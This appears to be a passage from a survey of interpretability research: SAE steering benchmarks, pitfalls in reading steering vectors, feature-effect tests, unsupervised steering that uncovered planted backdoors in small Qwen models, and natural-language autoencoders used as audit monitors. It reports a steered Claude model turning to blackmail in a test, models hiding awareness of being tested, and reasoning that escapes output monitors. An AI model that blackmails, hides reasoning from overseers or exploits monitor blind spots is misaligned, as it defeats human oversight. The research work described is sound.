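Tests of SAEs have concentrated on whether their features do better than simpler tools when the researcher already knows the concept. In AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, the plain difference of means was the best method for detecting a concept in a text. Prompting was the best method for steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

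AxBench scores a steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it is fluent, whether it follows the instruction and whether it includes the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero. Steering fails on the concept rating if it is too weak and on the other two if it is too strong.

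Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got much better steering from SAEs on the same benchmark, using Gemma 2 9B. Their SAEs came from the same public collection, but they mainly changed how they chose, labelled and used the features.

| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Descriptions on Neuronpedia, written by language models | Tags that users gave their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums |
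| Features tested | Features with existing labels | The 50 best matches between a feature and a tag, for each forum |
| Steering strength | One value for all features | Chosen separately for each feature |

To match features with tags, they treated each feature as a simple test for a subject. A feature predicts the tag "baseball", for instance, if it is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They scored the predictions by

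F = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

where TP counts correct predictions, FP false alarms and FN misses. The weight w makes rare and common tags comparable, and Jørgensen and Hansen set it so that false alarms are costly. For a tag on 5% of posts, one false alarm counts as much as about 53 misses. This favours features that are active only on clear cases of the subject. They then dropped features that a separate score predicted would steer badly.

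With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering did about as well as the benchmark's figure for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights, but still worse than prompting. The comparison with LoRA is loose because that figure comes from AxBench's original concepts, not the forum tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, which suggests that the tags are easier. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels alone would not explain why SAE steering had mostly closed the gap with prompting in including the concept.

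Their result restores the case for carefully chosen features, not for SAEs in general, and it doesn't address AxBench's finding on detection. Matching features with tags worked nearly as well without the separate score for steering, so a good label based on when a feature is active can often predict what the feature does. But the method needs thousands of tagged posts on the subject. An auditor could assemble those for a suspected subject, such as medicine or politics, but hardly for a secret that nobody has thought of.

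### Reading a steering vector with an SAE

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi showed in 2024 that using an SAE to find which features a steering vector contains can give misleading answers. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so it falls outside the range of inputs the SAE was trained on. It can also point away from a feature, which an SAE can't represent because its feature strengths are never negative.

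An invented example with two features shows both problems. The first dimension of an activation represents confessing and the second represents denying. The encoder subtracts 2 from each dimension and sets negative results to zero, and the decoder adds the 2 back.

| | Activation | SAE's read-out |
|---|---|---|
| Average confession | (7, 3) | (5, 1) |
| Average denial | (4, 8) | (2, 6) |
| Difference between the two rows above | (3, −5) | (3, −5) |
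| Steering vector fed directly into the SAE | (3, −5) | (1, 0) |

The SAE reconstructs both ordinary activations perfectly. Adding the steering vector raises confessing by 3 and lowers denying by 5. But when the SAE encodes the vector directly, only a confession feature is active, at 1. Its value is 1 instead of 3 because the encoder subtracts an offset meant for whole activations. The decrease of 5 in denying, which is the larger part of the vector, is missing from the SAE's output.

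Lengthening the vector fixes only the first error. Multiplying it by ten gives (30, −50), which the SAE represents as (28, 0). The value for confessing is now close to correct, but the effect on denying is still missing.

The lost part may matter most for a study of suppression. A vector that mainly weakens a denial might release something the model already had, whereas one that mainly promotes confession could supply it. In the example, the SAE makes the first kind of vector look like the second. Running the SAE on the original texts and then subtracting the feature strengths is safer because it keeps the negative values.

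### Features with the same label and different effects

Even when an SAE or transcoder decomposes an activation correctly, a feature's label may not show how the feature affects later computation. In May 2026, Goel and colleagues described two transcoder features that are both active on the question "What is the color of grass?" Both respond to texts about green and directly promote words for green, but inhibiting one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other has no effect.

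The two features have different effects because they drive different later features. The feature that matters connects to features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". The other connects to features for the codes programmers use for colours. Goel and colleagues therefore predicted that this second feature would matter when someone asked for the code for green, and inhibiting it did change the answer to the code for blue.

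They ranked each feature's connections by the weights between the features, adjusted for how the two are active together in real text. To find out whether this information helps, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when they inhibited it. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates, and its score was

(position of the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

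Zero is perfect, and guessing would give 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same texts and its downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing when given only the activating texts. Downstream features helped, but the best score was far from perfect. The groups were hard by design because their members had to look alike, so ordinary labels may do better on a typical set of features.

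Goel and colleagues also applied the idea to several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, which usually recognises the blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Only one feature had connections that suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it. The others connected to features for discussing it. Steering with the first feature made the model blackmail, but steering with any of the others did not. An auditor who had tried just one of the others might have concluded that desperation had nothing to do with the behaviour.

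A list of downstream connections is a limited kind of circuit analysis. It summarises many texts, so unlike an attribution graph, it doesn't have to start from an answer the model has already given.

### Steering without a hypothesis

Most of the steering methods discussed so far start with a concept the researcher chose. Random noise requires no such choice, but it barely helped with the planted facts. Mack (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, tried something in between by searching for vectors that have an unusually large effect on the network.

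The method adds a vector v at an early layer and trains it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. For a single prompt, the objective is to maximise

Σ ‖zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)‖ᵖ, summed over the tokens t, with the length of v fixed at R

Here zₜ(0) is the later layer's activation at token t without steering, and zₜ(v) is its activation with the vector added. The power p determines whether a moderate change at every token or a large change at one token scores higher. Suppose one vector changes two tokens by 3 each, and another changes them by 5 and 0. The first vector scores higher with p = 1 (6 to 5), and the second scores higher with p = 2 (25 to 18).

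Fixing the length matters because a long enough vector would change any network's activations and produce gibberish. At a suitable length, the trained vectors led to fluent but different answers, whereas random vectors of the same length usually reworded the original answer. Mack reasons that a short vector with a large effect must point along a direction that later layers use. Starting the search from different random vectors gives different results, and requiring the vectors to be at right angles adds variety.

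This approach suits dormant content because a trained vector might have the same effect as an unknown trigger. Mack gave small Qwen models backdoors on an arithmetic task, then trained vectors on a single prompt without the trigger. The vectors exposed the backdoors, but the method missed some subtler ones. A trigger that barely affects the layers the method measures would also be hard to find.

One steering vector, trained on a single arithmetic problem, also made a small Qwen base model write out its working, and the model's accuracy on other problems of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%. A fixed vector trained on one problem can't contain the answers to the others, so the model must already have been able to do much of the arithmetic. This doesn't show that the model was hiding the ability, because a base model has no training as an assistant and may not have treated the prompt as a request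 for careful work.

The search doesn't select for what matters to an auditor. A related version of the method, which changes an MLP's weights instead of adding a vector, made the model do its arithmetic in Portuguese. This is a large change inside the network, but it doesn't help someone looking for a secret. A person still has to read the steered answers and judge which ones matter.

### Changed priorities

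Mixed results like these have changed what the large interpretability teams work on. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that its team had moved away from reverse-engineering whole networks. The team would instead work directly on safety problems and measure progress on "proxy tasks", concrete tasks that show whether a method brings the real goal closer. The paper's leading example is steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being tested.

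The team's experience with SAEs was one reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that nobody knew what a given improvement in accuracy meant for understanding a model. The team learned more from testing predictions. For example, it expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false.

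One commenter on the post objects that choosing research by its expected impact discourages the open-ended work that leads to scientific breakthroughs. The team doesn't rule out that the more ambitious goal could succeed with more time.

At least one researcher is now more optimistic about that goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that single neurons are mostly understandable and that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. In an early image model, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same training data and model size, 99% to 100% of them did. If the same is true of language models, researchers could trace circuits through the network's own neurons, without the reconstruction errors that SAEs and transcoders introduce. Cammarata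 presents this as a working hypothesis.

Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim used to be to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by splitting the network into readable parts and describing how they interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so people reading its output can catch less.

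Translating activations into text has gone better than tracing complete mechanisms, and Anthropic already builds monitors on such tools. A leading example is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May 2026. Like an SAE, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a passage of ordinary language:

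activation h → written description → rebuilt activation ĥ

One copy of the model under study learns to write a description of an activation, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two copies together to make the rebuilt activation, ĥ, as close as possible to the original, h. Unlike the training of activation oracles, this requires no labelled examples.

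During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to automated agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without the model's training data, which the human teams in the earlier auditing game had relied on.

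The training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activation accurately, whether or not they are true. Leaving out information the second copy needs makes the rebuilt activation worse, so the training favours including it. But the training doesn't penalise a plausible detail that the second copy ignores. The first copy, a capable language model, could add "the user is probably testing me" because that would fit the conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with independent methods, and Anthropic's team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Like SAEs, the descriptions can also miss inhibited content, because they start from activations.
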